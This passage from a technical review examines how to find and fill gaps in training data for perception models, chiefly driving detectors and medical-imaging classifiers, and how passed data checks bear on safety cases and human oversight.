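Labelling may also explain some of the improvement, as in the wheelchair study. Panev and colleagues labelled the synthetic test images and the added real images in the same way. Two AI models proposed boxes, and a person accepted or rejected them. The added images could therefore have taught the detectors how these models draw boxes. The nine detectors scored between 81% and 94% before retraining and between 92% and 96% after it. Such similar final scores would be expected if part of the gain came from a shared labelling style.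 Testing on real images with independent labels would help show whether it did.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, generated training videos for a detector that locates objects in three dimensions. They used nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes recorded with six cameras. Their method works in rounds:

1. Test the detector on the validation scenes, select the 75 with the lowest scores, and list up to four weak classes for each.
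2. Find training scenes with a similar layout and similar movement of the car.
3. Have an AI agent edit the first frame of each training scene by adding objects or changing the weather.
4. Generate a labelled video from the edited frame, add it to the training data, and train the detector again.

The baseline, which they call dataset replay, generates a new version of nearly every training scene without choosing any targets.

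| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.8 |
| Real plus replay | 0.94 | 41.9 |
| Real plus targeted, round 1 | 0.17 | 44.2 |
| Real plus targeted, round 3 | 0.48 | 46.0 |

Targeted videos produced a larger gain than replay did, with about half as many frames. They also helped the three classes with the fewest labels: bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles. Replay barely improved results for motorcycles and construction vehicles, and worsened them for bicycles.

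However, Yao and colleagues used the same validation scenes to choose the targets and to measure the result. They never put an edited validation scene into the training data, but the agent saw pictures of the difficult scenes and tried to reproduce their conditions. The detector may therefore have improved more on these scenes than it would on new streets.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, because replay adds no new objects. The team tried choosing scenes at random and giving the agent no list of weak classes, but they report only how this changed the agent's edits. The agent inserted objects in 34% of cases, compared with 97% when it had targets. They give no detection score for the random version, so the benefit could still come largely from having more objects in the videos, whatever their class.

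A third study, *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025), selects existing images instead of generating new ones. It starts with a random 10% of the data and adds images likely to contain chosen rare classes. Targeting bicycles and motorcycles improved detection of both, but the overall improvement stayed the same. Developers who look only at the overall score could therefore miss the benefit of filling a gap.

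These results favour targeted additions, but the targets were mostly chosen from a detector's failures rather than from low label counts. An engineer quoted in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) describes selecting more samples from parts of the operational design domain where the model performs poorly, such as night or snow. An ontology check can find absent classes before there is a model to test, but for classes that are present but rare, the first model's errors are probably a better guide to what to collect next.

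### Collecting the missing images

Developers may already have the images they need in unlabelled recordings. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes how the developers of BADAS, a system that anticipates collisions from dashboard video, searched theirs. The first commercial version was trained on about 40,000 labelled clips and was unreliable with animals, night-time intersections and bad weather. The developers ran it on millions of unlabelled drives and sent the clips it rated as risky to human annotators. They also searched directly for the weak categories, such as animal crossings and fog. According to the paper, the next version had 178,500 labelled videos.

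The direct search matters because a model's own risk score may miss hazards the model has never learned to recognize. If the model gives a clip of a deer beside the road a low risk score, it will not select that clip. A text search for "deer" doesn't depend on the collision model, and developers can take the search terms from the classes that the ontology check flagged.

Search tools can make mistakes too, and *SearchAD* (2026) is a benchmark for testing them on 90 classes that are rare in driving data. The classes include animals, snowy scenes and invalid road signs. Some, such as pets, are common in daily life but appear in few driving images. Only one of the benchmark's source data sets contains examples of all 90 classes, so developers may have to search several collections to fill their gaps.

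If existing recordings don't contain the missing class, developers have to make new ones. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a process for urban driving that compares existing data sets with the required operational domain and uses the gaps to plan the next recordings. It also warns that a different camera viewpoint can make data less transferable. Photographs of tow trucks taken from a pavement would fill the gap in the counts, but the trucks would look different in images from a camera behind a car's windscreen.

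### Generating them instead

Software can produce scenes that would be dangerous or impractical to record, such as a tow-truck operator standing in fast traffic, but the labels may be wrong. Yao and colleagues tested a version of their method in which the agent planned all its edits at once, without seeing the results. In 117 of 1,248 attempts to insert an object, the system accepted the edit although the target area had not changed. These edits can leave a label for an object that isn't in the picture. A query would count the missing object, and the detector would learn to identify an empty stretch of road as a pedestrian.

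In the main version, the agent receives the edited image and any error message after each step, and can try again. A second AI model adjusts the label to fit the object as drawn. Developers who generate images to fill a gap should have similar checks and run the ontology queries only on images that pass.

In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kassel propose the most systematic plan for repairing gaps, which uses synthetic images for both testing and training. Developers would first generate test images for combinations of conditions in the operational design domain, using more detailed combinations where safety depends on them. After finding where the detector fails, they would generate training images for those situations, mix them with real data, and repeat the cycle.

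Moustafa and colleagues express the performance requirement for each situation *o* as:

P(*s* ≥ τ | *o*) ≥ 1 − α

Here *s* is the detector's score, τ is the lowest acceptable score, and α is the accepted chance that the true score is below τ. Suppose developers want to be 95% sure that a detector finds at least 90% of tow trucks. The full emergency-vehicle model found 15 of 16. If all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, that result gives only a 52% chance that the true rate is at least 90%. The model might be good enough, but the developers need more test images to find out. Finding 28 of 28 tow trucks would meet the requirement.

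A result of 0 out of 16 leaves no such doubt. Moustafa and colleagues would call it a confirmed performance gap. They would call the result of 15 out of 16 a data gap, because there is too little data to judge. With this distinction, developers could avoid collecting training images for a class the detector already handles well.

More training data can correct some failures but not others. If the training data contains few images of tow trucks at night, adding more should help. If blur has removed every visible difference between a tow truck and an ordinary lorry, thousands of similar images won't restore it, and the developers would need a better camera, another sensor or a narrower operational domain. A query returns the same low count in both cases, so someone has to look at the images before deciding what to do.

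Moustafa and colleagues calculate a detector's total risk by multiplying the risk in each situation by how often the situation occurs and adding the results. They conclude that even small errors in rare situations can significantly raise the total. But the formula implies the opposite unless the harm is exceptionally severe, because it gives rare situations little weight, just as overall accuracy does with rare classes. Their first formula avoids this problem by setting a separate requirement for each situation.

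The paper presents a concept and reports no experiment. As with artificial fog, generated training images may improve results on generated tests without helping on real roads. Developers should therefore keep a separate set of real images to measure whether filling each gap improves the model.

Wiesbrock suggests generating the dataset from the specification instead of repairing a finished one. Developers would draw scene descriptions from a probabilistic ontology and turn each into an image. This could give the dataset the intended proportions from the start, but the images would still have to be realistic enough for a model to learn from.

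### Selecting data by operational domain

Developers with a large general collection may need to remove images as well as add them. Rabe, in a doctoral project at Technische Universität Ilmenau, proposes to do both with a formal description of the operational design domain. The process has five steps:

1. Describe the domain in ordinary language.
2. Identify its dimensions, such as road type, weather and the presence of other vehicles.
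3. Write a formal list of scenarios. Each combines the movements of the system's own vehicle and of others nearby with a description of the environment, and constraints exclude implausible combinations.
4. Examine which of the dimensions an existing data set covers.
5. Remove the images that no scenario needs, and collect more where a scenario has too few.

Each scenario is linked to the data points that show it, which Rabe calls its support. Developers can then check whether every scenario has support, whether each has at least a minimum amount, and whether the distribution is unbiased. They can also use the links to name the scenarios an image represents if a regulator asks why it is in the training set.

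Rabe expects this selection to shrink data sets substantially without reducing performance. This has not yet been shown, as tests on the public driving collections KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes are still planned. The tests will need to compare the selected images with a random selection of the same size, because a large driving collection may contain so many similar images that removing some at random would do little harm.

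Removing images from outside the domain could also make rare classes harder to learn. Suppose a car will drive only on motorways by day, and its developers have 60 photographs of tow trucks, 50 of them taken in cities. A strict selection would keep ten. The city photographs show the wrong roads but still show what different tow trucks look like. Developers could keep them for training and apply the strict selection only to the test set. They would need to train the model with and without the city photographs to find out which works better.

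### How many examples are enough

No study here establishes a minimum number of images that works for every class. In the emergency-vehicle experiment, 84 tow-truck images gave a good result on a small test, while 20 hazy images gave a doubtful one. Fog affects the appearance of every category, so the model had to learn more from the 20 images than from the 84. The network may also have learned useful features of trucks during pretraining.

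The benefit of each extra image usually falls as a data set grows. In an experiment on *SHIFT* (2022), a large synthetic driving data set, performance kept improving as driving sequences were added, up to 3,000, but by less and less. The data from Yao and colleagues show a similar pattern. The first targeted videos, at 0.17 synthetic frames for each real one, raised mAP by 4.4 points over real data alone. A further batch of almost twice as many frames added only 1.8 points.

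Coverage can also reduce the number of images needed. Jiang and Wang compared 1,300 images that met their requirements with 1,768 that did not, and 2,500 with 3,260, apparently to show that the smaller sets could do as well. That would be a reduction of about a quarter. But they deliberately left the required images out of the comparison sets, so the reduction relative to an ordinary random set is probably smaller.

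The count also depends on what developers treat as one example. The 178,500 labelled videos for BADAS yield about two million training clips, or roughly 11 per video. Clips from the same video are likely to share a road, a camera and the weather. Fewer than 100 foggy drives could therefore meet a requirement for 1,000 foggy clips, so it is better to set the minimum as a number of separate drives or scenes.

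Developers can use a learning curve to estimate how many tow-truck images their own system needs. They train the detector on a quarter, half and then all of their tow-truck images, keep the rest of the training set the same, and measure recall on a separate set of tow trucks each time. Suppose recall is 0.60 with 21 images, 0.75 with 42 and 0.88 with 84. It is still rising quickly, so collecting more images is worthwhile. If recall is instead 0.87 with 42 images and 0.88 with 84, another 84 similar images will probably add little, and the developers should look at which trucks the detector still misses.

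Developers should train the model several times at each training-set size, because chance could easily produce a difference of a few points. They also need enough test vehicles to measure the change, because with only 16 tow trucks, one more detection raises recall by about 6 percentage points. This is too much work for every combination in an ontology, but developers could do it for a few important classes and conditions and use the results to set minimum counts for similar ones.

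## Gaps that the labels do not show

The queries count labels and do not examine the images, so a data set can meet every minimum even if its "tow trucks" are mislabelled lorries or a hundred of its pictures show the same truck.

### Wrong and missing labels

Suppose a data set has 20,000 emergency vehicles in five categories and no tow trucks. The labellers choose the wrong category 2% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other five categories in the ontology. They then mislabel 400 vehicles, about 80 of them as tow trucks. The query returns these 80, close to the 84 in the full emergency-vehicle set, so the class passes the check even though the data set has no tow trucks.

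With *N* vehicles, *K* classes and an error rate of ε, an absent class receives about

*N*ε / (*K* − 1)

labels. This number grows with the data set, so a fixed minimum is easier to meet by mistake in a large set than in a small one. If the 20,000 vehicles include 40 real tow trucks, the query returns about 119, and two-thirds of those labels are wrong. Real mistakes are less evenly spread. Labellers are more likely to confuse a tow truck with a heavy rescue vehicle than with a police car, so a class that resembles a common one will collect more false labels.

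For rare classes, the remedy is cheap. Someone can look through 80 supposed tow trucks in a few minutes.

An error rate of 2% is realistic. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts check samples from four well-known data sets for objects with the wrong class and visible objects with no label.

| Data set | Wrong class | No label |
|---|---|---|
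| Cityscapes | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| COCO | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| KITTI | 3.4% | 41.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 1.4% | 18.6% |

The wrong-class figures come from small samples and could be off by one to two and a half points. KITTI's 41.5% includes objects in regions that its makers marked as "don't care".

Most of the unlabelled objects are small. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the data sets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. In KITTI, the number of missing objects they found was 57.4% of the number of original labels. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was fairly certain, the figure fell to 2.4%.

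Missing labels make a count too low, but they do more harm in training. If labellers consistently skip distant vehicles, the detector learns to ignore them, and a query that counts tow trucks does not reveal the problem because the labelled nearby ones are enough to meet the minimum.

Developers can search for label errors by running an existing detector over the images and reviewing its boxes that match no label. Penquitt and colleagues compared three published methods with the simple rule of reviewing the most confident boxes first. The simple rule did best on all four data sets, but at its best setting it found only 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% in Cityscapes, where 72% of the boxes it flagged were false alarms. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, reports that up to 66% of the label errors went undetected and that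 careless correction can introduce more errors than it removes.

### A full class with a missing variety

Labels can be correct but too coarse. The best-known cases come from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined models that did well on a diagnosis as a whole but badly on some forms of it. They call the unrecognised subsets "hidden stratification".

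One model was built to detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. It ranked positive cases above negative ones 87% of the time. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the drains in the test images and found that the figure was 94% for patients with a drain and 77% for those without.

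About 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, so the easier group dominated the overall score. But patients with a drain are already receiving treatment, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. A query for "pneumothorax" would have returned plenty of cases without showing how few had no drain, and those were the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Rarity can have a similar effect. A model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases and about a third of the misses.

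However, the varieties a model handles badly aren't always rare. In a third collection, which labels X-rays of limbs only as normal or abnormal, degenerative joint disease was present in 43% of the abnormal cases, yet the model scored 0.76 on it. It scored 0.98 on metal implants, which were present in 11%. Implants are easy to see, whereas the signs of joint disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal. More images with equally poor labels would probably not have helped much.

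Some tow trucks lift one end of a car with a hook or a frame, and others carry the whole car on a flat bed. If all 84 tow trucks in a set are of the first kind, a query that goes one level deeper will expose the gap, provided that the ontology lists flatbeds and the labellers distinguished them. These conditions are much harder to meet for something like the chest drain, which is a treatment and not a kind of pneumothorax. An expert listing the forms of the disease would have had no reason to include it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise argues that, in medical records generally, the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the information developers have.

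### A hundred frames of one truck

A car that waits behind a tow truck for ten seconds, recording ten frames a second, produces a hundred images of a tow truck. They all count towards the minimum, although the detector learns little more from them than from one.

Survey researchers have a formula for a related problem, interviewing several people from the same household. If *n* images fall into groups of *m*, and ρ measures how alike the images in a group are, from 0 to 1, they are worth about

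*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent images. A hundred images of ten trucks, ten of each, are worth about 18 if ρ is 0.5. A hundred frames of one truck are worth about one if ρ is 0.9. The formula is meant for estimating averages, so for training it is only a rough guide.

*BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models, describes a way to thin out such frames. The method compares a model's internal representations of neighbouring frames and treats a run of nearly identical ones as a single segment. It keeps about √*L* frames from a segment of *L*, with a minimum of two. This removed about 15% of the training frames. The method would still keep ten of the hundred frames of the tow truck, so developers who want to know how many different trucks appear in their data should give each truck an identifier and count the identifiers.

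Driving data sets often include identifiers for objects that software has tracked from frame to frame. Neighbouring cameras that film the same object at the same time can also create duplicates. In *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026), removing 4.1–8.6% of 187,265 candidate labels lost none of the 95,266 tracked objects.

Tracking doesn't help when a car passes the same parked truck on Monday and again on Thursday, because the truck gets a new identifier each time. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) notes that automotive data commonly contain repeated routes, which produce nearly overlapping frames in separate recordings. If Monday's frames go into the training set and Thursday's into the test set, the detector can score well because it was trained on the same truck. Developers can reduce the risk by splitting the data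 by place as well as by date.

### What every tow truck has in common

Suppose that all 84 tow trucks are different, but every photo of them shows a motorway by day, while the other vehicles appear in all kinds of places. The detector may learn that a large vehicle on a hard shoulder is a tow truck. A query that counts pairs of classes and conditions will find no tow trucks at night if the labels include the time of day, but no query can reveal that the trucks were all on motorways unless the labels include the type of road. Test images from the same source will have the same pattern, so the detector's test score won't reveal the gap either.

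Such a pattern is called a spurious correlation when a model relies on it even though it doesn't determine the right answer. The classifier that detected snow instead of telling huskies from wolves relied on one. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives another example, the strong correlation between gender and hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Researchers could recognise that correlation because the collection has labels for both.

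Finding gaps that the labels do not show requires looking inside the model or going back to the training images. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traced how features inside an image classifier influence each other and found that the classifier associated graffiti with freight wagons and bird feeders with hummingbirds. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added an artificial patch to training pictures of sheep, and the model learned to use the patch to recognise sheep. Studying the model's response to a test image without the patch could not expose this shortcut, but finding the training images that most influenced the response did, because they showed sheep with the patch.

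Both methods need a trained model, and a person still has to judge the result. Freight wagons often have graffiti, so associating graffiti with wagons is harmful only if the model misses clean wagons or mistakes painted walls for wagons.

### Letting a model tag the images

When a label is missing, another model can supply it. A scene-graph model lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as "tow truck, behind, police car", and developers can load these directly as triples. A vision-language model accepts an image and text, so developers can give it the ontology's terms and ask which ones apply to the image. This avoids the fixed list of objects that limited CADE, the tool by Barzamini and Rahimi.

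Some data sets already get their labels from a model. *EventDrive* (2026) used a vision-language model to label the weather, time of day, road surface and type of surroundings in each image. A query counts these labels whether or not they are correct, so the model's accuracy matters as much as a human labeller's would.

Accuracy on weather depends heavily on the conditions. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 800 frames from northern Europe, 100 for each combination in the table. An answer of "fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog.

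| True weather | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

A query for fog at night would find only 74 of the 200 foggy night frames. Two other models did even worse on light fog at night, scoring 4% and 5%.

The model also marked snow in 53 of the 200 clear frames. In 47 of those, it marked the road as snow-covered, so it was probably detecting snow on the ground, while the human labels referred to falling snow. A data set recorded on clear days after a snowfall could therefore pass a check for falling snow. Developers can prevent this confusion by defining falling snow and snow on the ground as separate conditions in the ontology and in the instructions to the model.

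In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models on roads and their surroundings. They collected ten images for each of 232 elements of an operational design domain and asked the models to identify the elements. The table shows the models' recall.

| Model | Overall | Weather | Scenery | Road markings | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
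| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. Ünal and colleagues give no separate figures for lighting or road type, and most of their images show daytime scenes. One result suggests that the models have trouble identifying road type. GPT-4o's recall was 0.40 when it chose from a plain list of all 232 elements, but 0.22 when it first identified the road type and then chose only from elements that fit it. They attribute the drop to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second. The best instructions, which gave definitions and asked for step-by-step reasoning in five separate subject areas, brought recall to 0.73.

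Ünal and colleagues consider that too low for a car to rely on while driving but good enough for checking data offline, where people can review the results. The reviewers would also have to remove false alarms. On a second data set with fewer and more familiar elements, 18% to 54% of the models' detections were wrong.

### Correcting for a tagger's mistakes

Developers can measure a tagger's errors on a small sample and allow for them. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a model that measures how well text fits an image. They cropped each pedestrian from the images in three driving and railway data sets, had CLIP choose between descriptions such as "adult" and "young", and checked 60 examples of each attribute by hand.

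In the railway images, CLIP's tag "construction worker" had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.55. If CLIP tags 100 people as construction workers, about 65 of them are, and the data contain about 118 construction workers (65 / 0.55). This correction fails when the data contain no construction workers, because every such tag is then wrong, whatever precision the tagger had elsewhere. Someone therefore needs to check the tagged images before concluding that a rare class is present.

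Wrong tags also blur the difference between groups when developers test a finished model. Let *a* be the model's error rate on tagged images and *b* its error rate on the others. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of those two groups that the tagger got right. If the model's errors don't depend on the tagger's, the true error rate for the attribute is

(*aq* − *b*(1 − *p*)) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

For construction workers, *p* is 0.65 and *q* is 0.97. If a detector misses 40% of the people tagged as workers and 20% of the others, the formula gives a true miss rate of 51% for workers.

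Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on CelebA, where the real attributes are known. An image classifier that should have recognised every portrait as a person failed on 69% of the women wearing hats. The estimate from CLIP's tags alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% against a true figure of 51%. They also found that the two models' errors are not always independent. A worker who is blurred or half hidden is likely to be hard for both models.

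### Finding weak groups without a list

Tagging still requires someone to think of the attribute. Another family of methods looks for groups of images on which a model does badly, without a list of attributes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple version:

1. Run the trained model on labelled test images and record its mistakes.
2. For each image, take the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final answer. Images that the network treats as similar have similar numbers.
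3. Have a clustering algorithm divide the images of one class into two to five groups by these numbers.
4. Compare the groups' error rates, and look at the images in the best and worst groups to see how they differ.

In the pneumothorax images, 84% of the group with few errors had a chest drain, compared with 17% of the group with many, so a person comparing the groups would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both groups (26% and 29%), as was joint disease (8% and 12%).

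*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) offers a reason why such methods can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore variations that don't affect the answer, such as the type of scanner. Those variations may still cause errors, but they are largely missing from the numbers that the algorithm clusters. Halimi and colleagues instead grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each contains, measured directly from the pixels. A model's scores differed more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, in some cases by nearly twice as much. However, the groups are hard to describe, and a developer can't easily collect more images with a given balance of fine and coarse detail.

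For object detectors, *VISLIX* (2025) clusters individual objects that the detector missed or wrongly reported. It includes the area around each object, so a cluster can reflect the surroundings as well as the object itself. For example, one cluster could contain tow trucks missed on city streets.

Naming the groups is also difficult. Domino, a widely used method, picks the description that best fits the centre of the group from a prepared set of texts, so it can't name a group "chest drain" unless someone put that term in the set (*CB-SLICE*, 2026). On CelebA, Gannamaneni and colleagues found Domino's descriptions too general to be useful, and its top group contained 64% of the classifier's mistakes. A second method, Spotlight, gave no descriptions. A third correctly mentioned hats but not the combinations that made errors most frequent. The team's own method, which searched combinations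 of tagged attributes, placed the six worst groups among its top seven, but the test favoured it because the reference groups were also combinations of attributes from its list.

*GH-ESD* (2025) combines the two approaches for object detection. A language model suggests situations in which the detector might fail, a vision-language model finds matching objects, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common in those situations. This removes the need for a fixed list, though the method can confirm a suggestion only if some test images match it.

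### What each method can find

A query can find a gap in any class that the ontology names, even if the data contains no examples of it. Clustering can also find classes that the ontology doesn't name, but only if the data contains examples of them. The table shows how this applies to tow trucks, assuming that the labels are correct and that the ontology includes tow trucks but not flatbeds.

| Gap | Query from the ontology | Clustering a model's errors |
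|---|---|---|
| No tow trucks in the training or test data | Found | Not found |
| No tow trucks in the training data, some in the test data | Found | Likely to be found |
| Few flatbeds in the training data, some in the test data | Not found | Found if the model fails on them and groups them together |
| No flatbeds in the training or test data | Not found | Not found |

Developers can also run the queries before training, whereas most methods for finding spurious correlations start from the cases on which a trained model does badly, as *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out. Developers could use a general-purpose network to cluster the training images earlier, but without errors to compare, they would learn which images look alike but not which ones a model will do badly on.

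Clustering can therefore reveal classes that are missing from the ontology. If a weak group turns out to consist of flatbeds, developers can add a flatbed class, have a vision-language model find likely examples in the existing images, and check those by hand. An ordinary query can then count flatbeds in every new version of the data, including versions that contain none.

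## What a passed check contributes to a safety case

A manufacturer has to convince someone outside the development team, such as a regulator, that its finished system is safe enough to use. In many industries it does this with a safety case, also called an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard is acceptable safety because no argument can show that a car or a train carries no risk.

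Almendra, Silva and Campelo, in *An Ontology for Safety Assurance Information Management*, list standards and guidance that require or recommend safety cases for defence equipment, railway signalling, road vehicles and infusion pumps. In one of their examples, the hazard is that patients give themselves too many doses from a pump, and a requirement addresses it by setting a minimum time between doses. The safety case links the hazard to the requirement and explains why the requirement is sufficient. The pump's published requirements specification doesn't state the hazard, so an engineer who read only the specification might shorten the waiting time without knowing why it was there.

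Almendra and colleagues built an ontology to find missing links of this kind and wrote some of its completeness rules in SPARQL. A query can check for hazards that have no requirement much as it checks for classes that have no image.

Ashmore and colleagues argue that any safety argument for machine learning has to consider the data, because the data encode what developers want the model to do. They also expect evidence from the later stages of training, verification and deployment. The ontology check supplies evidence only about the data.

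### From passed data to a safe car

Suppose the full emergency-vehicle set passes every query. To conclude that a car with a detector trained on it is acceptably safe around emergency vehicles, the manufacturer needs all of these premises:

1. The ontology includes every class and condition that matters for safety.
2. The labels are correct.
3. The minimum counts and target proportions are suitable.
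4. The model learned from the data that the developers checked, and from nothing else.
5. The place of use still matches the ontology's description of it.
6. From complete data, the model learned features that really identify each class.
7. The rest of the car responds safely to what the detector reports.

If the manufacturer were 95% sure of each of the seven premises, and its doubts were independent, it would be only about 70% sure that all of them hold. If any premise is false, the argument from the passed check to the car's safety fails, though the car may still be safe.

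The check is weaker if the ontology has omissions, labels are wrong or targets are badly chosen, and a planner can mishandle a correct detection. The premises about unchecked data, change and learned features concern what happens between building the data set and driving on the road, and each can fail even if the developers did the check perfectly.

### Data that nobody checked

Vonderhaar and colleagues used transfer learning, meaning they took a network already trained on other data and continued training it on their own. The publicly released YOLOv8 detectors are pretrained on about 118,000 COCO images. If the team started from one of these, the network had already learned from over 200 images for every image the queries covered.

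Pretraining can fill a gap in the dataset, which may partly explain why the detector trained without fog still got six of the 15 hazy test images right. It can also introduce faults that no query on the 504 images could reveal, such as a tendency to associate an object with its usual background.

COCO is public, so developers could at least query its labels, although these include trucks but not tow trucks. Many larger models were trained on web collections whose contents nobody has listed. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that existing verification methods cannot scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for such foundation models, and recommends a "trust but verify" approach to them.

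Developers could make the premise true by training from scratch, but a detector that had learned from only 504 images would probably be much worse. It is better to drop the premise and treat the pretrained network as a bought-in component. Developers then run the ontology queries on the test set as well, to check that it contains enough tow trucks at night and in haze to measure how well the finished detector finds them, whatever data it learned from. Ashmore and colleagues likewise want developers to produce verification data independently of the training data, and allow them to choose it deliberately to test a particular point.

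The queries on the developers' own training set are still useful, because the detector takes its list of classes from that set.

### Domains that change

Traditional machine learning assumes that the data a model receives in use follow the same distribution as its training data. According to the National Academies, algorithms built on this assumption break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

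The effect on the check depends on what changes. If a city introduces motorcycle ambulances, developers can add a class to the ontology, and the query will return zero until they collect images. If tow trucks become more common, the developers may need to revise a target. But if an ambulance service repaints its fleet, the class and the labels stay the same, so the query for emergency medical vehicles still returns 103, even if none of those images shows the new colours.

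The usual reply is to rerun the queries whenever the domain changes, but this only helps after someone has noticed the new ambulances and updated the ontology or the data. The same queries on the same data and ontology will always return the same counts. Rerunning them takes little work, since they already exist, and Rabe plans to build a check against the operational design domain into the automated pipeline that tests each new version of the software.

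Cars already on the road can help with this. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes a "data flywheel", in which a manufacturer finds wrong predictions in use, sends the recordings to be relabelled, retrains the model and reinstalls it in the cars. By early 2026 Tesla's version had taken in over 9 billion miles of supervised driving. Waymo uses a second model to find poor driving in more than 100 million miles driven autonomously. If a car meets a new design of ambulance once in 100,000 miles, a fleet that covers 100 million miles will record about 1,000 encounters, while a small company with a million miles will record about ten.

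A flywheel can correct only mistakes that someone or something detects. If the car classifies a repainted ambulance as a delivery van and no incident follows, the recording may never reach a labeller. Each round of retraining also produces a new model, so the manufacturer needs new test results for its safety case as well as new counts, because the old results describe the previous model.

The National Academies warn against relying on one model that is robust to every possible change, because such a model may be so conservative that it performs poorly. They call for research on combining robustness with adaptation in real time. Meanwhile, a manufacturer can list in its safety case the events that would make the check out of date, such as a move to another city or a new camera. If people watch for these events, the manufacturer has a reasonable chance of keeping the ontology's description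 current.

### Complete data and the wrong features

A model can learn the wrong thing from data that pass every query. Suppose the ontology includes amber warning lights as a condition, and 504 photographs of single vehicles divide as follows:

| | Amber lights on | Amber lights off |
|---|---|---|
| Tow trucks | 80 | 4 |
| Other vehicles | 20 | 400 |

Every combination occurs at least four times, so the data pass a check with a minimum of four. But a model that had learned only "amber lights mean tow truck" would classify 480 of the 504 vehicles correctly, or 95%. On the road, it would miss tow trucks with their lights off and mistake gritting lorries for tow trucks.

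The National Academies describe this kind of shortcut as a pervasive risk of statistical learning. They also give the best answer to it, which is that developers who can anticipate a misleading correlation can design the training data to break it. Here they would need lights on half of the tow trucks and half of the other vehicles. The lights-only rule would then be right just 50% of the time, and the model would have to learn a better rule.

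An ontology helps detect correlations between classes and conditions because a query can compare how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. Removing a correlation can move the data away from natural proportions, since real tow trucks, for example, often have their lights on.

An experiment cited by Vonderhaar and colleagues suggests that the mix of training images affects what a model can do. A model trained only on clear images did well only on clear images, one trained on blurred images could handle clear and blurred images but not noisy ones, and one trained on a mixture handled all three. This supports including varied conditions, but it doesn't show which features the models used.

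Developers can break only the correlations they think of. For safety-critical systems, the National Academies' goal is to guarantee that every relationship a model learns has a causal basis. Methods for this often need controlled interventions that may be hard to arrange, such as photographing the same tow truck with its lights on and off. Tools that trace an answer to particular pixels or training examples can help, but the academies compare them to software debuggers and say they are just as labour-intensive.

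Two training runs on the same data can also produce models that rely on different features. The query results would be identical for both, so evidence about which features a model uses has to come from the trained model.

### Taking people out of the loop

Vonderhaar and colleagues hope checks like theirs will help take humans out of the loop, so that no expert has to confirm each decision. They reason that showing a training set is safe would increase trust in the whole model, not just in individual decisions. They consider humans to be out of the loop already in autonomous driving, and suggest that future research look at domains such as cancer diagnosis.

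Their own experiment is evidence against going that far. The full data set passed the check, yet the detector trained on it missed 41% of the vehicles. The team attributes this to the small number of images and did not try to maximise overall performance. A larger set would probably have given better results, but the query results did not reveal the problem.

A reviewer also does a different job from the check, which examines the training data rather than the model's answers. Suppose a model misses 5% of cancers and a doctor who reviews its answers catches four-fifths of those, so that together they miss 1%. Without the doctor, five times as many cancers would be missed. To decide whether that increase is acceptable, a hospital needs both the model's miss rate and the doctor's, and a count of training images provides neither.

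Vonderhaar and colleagues define a safe system as one that, among other things, prevents severe harm when something unexpected happens. Handing the decision to a person is one way to do that. A driver may not have time to take over, but a doctor reading a scan usually has minutes or hours, so the argument for removing the person is weaker in cancer diagnosis than in driving.

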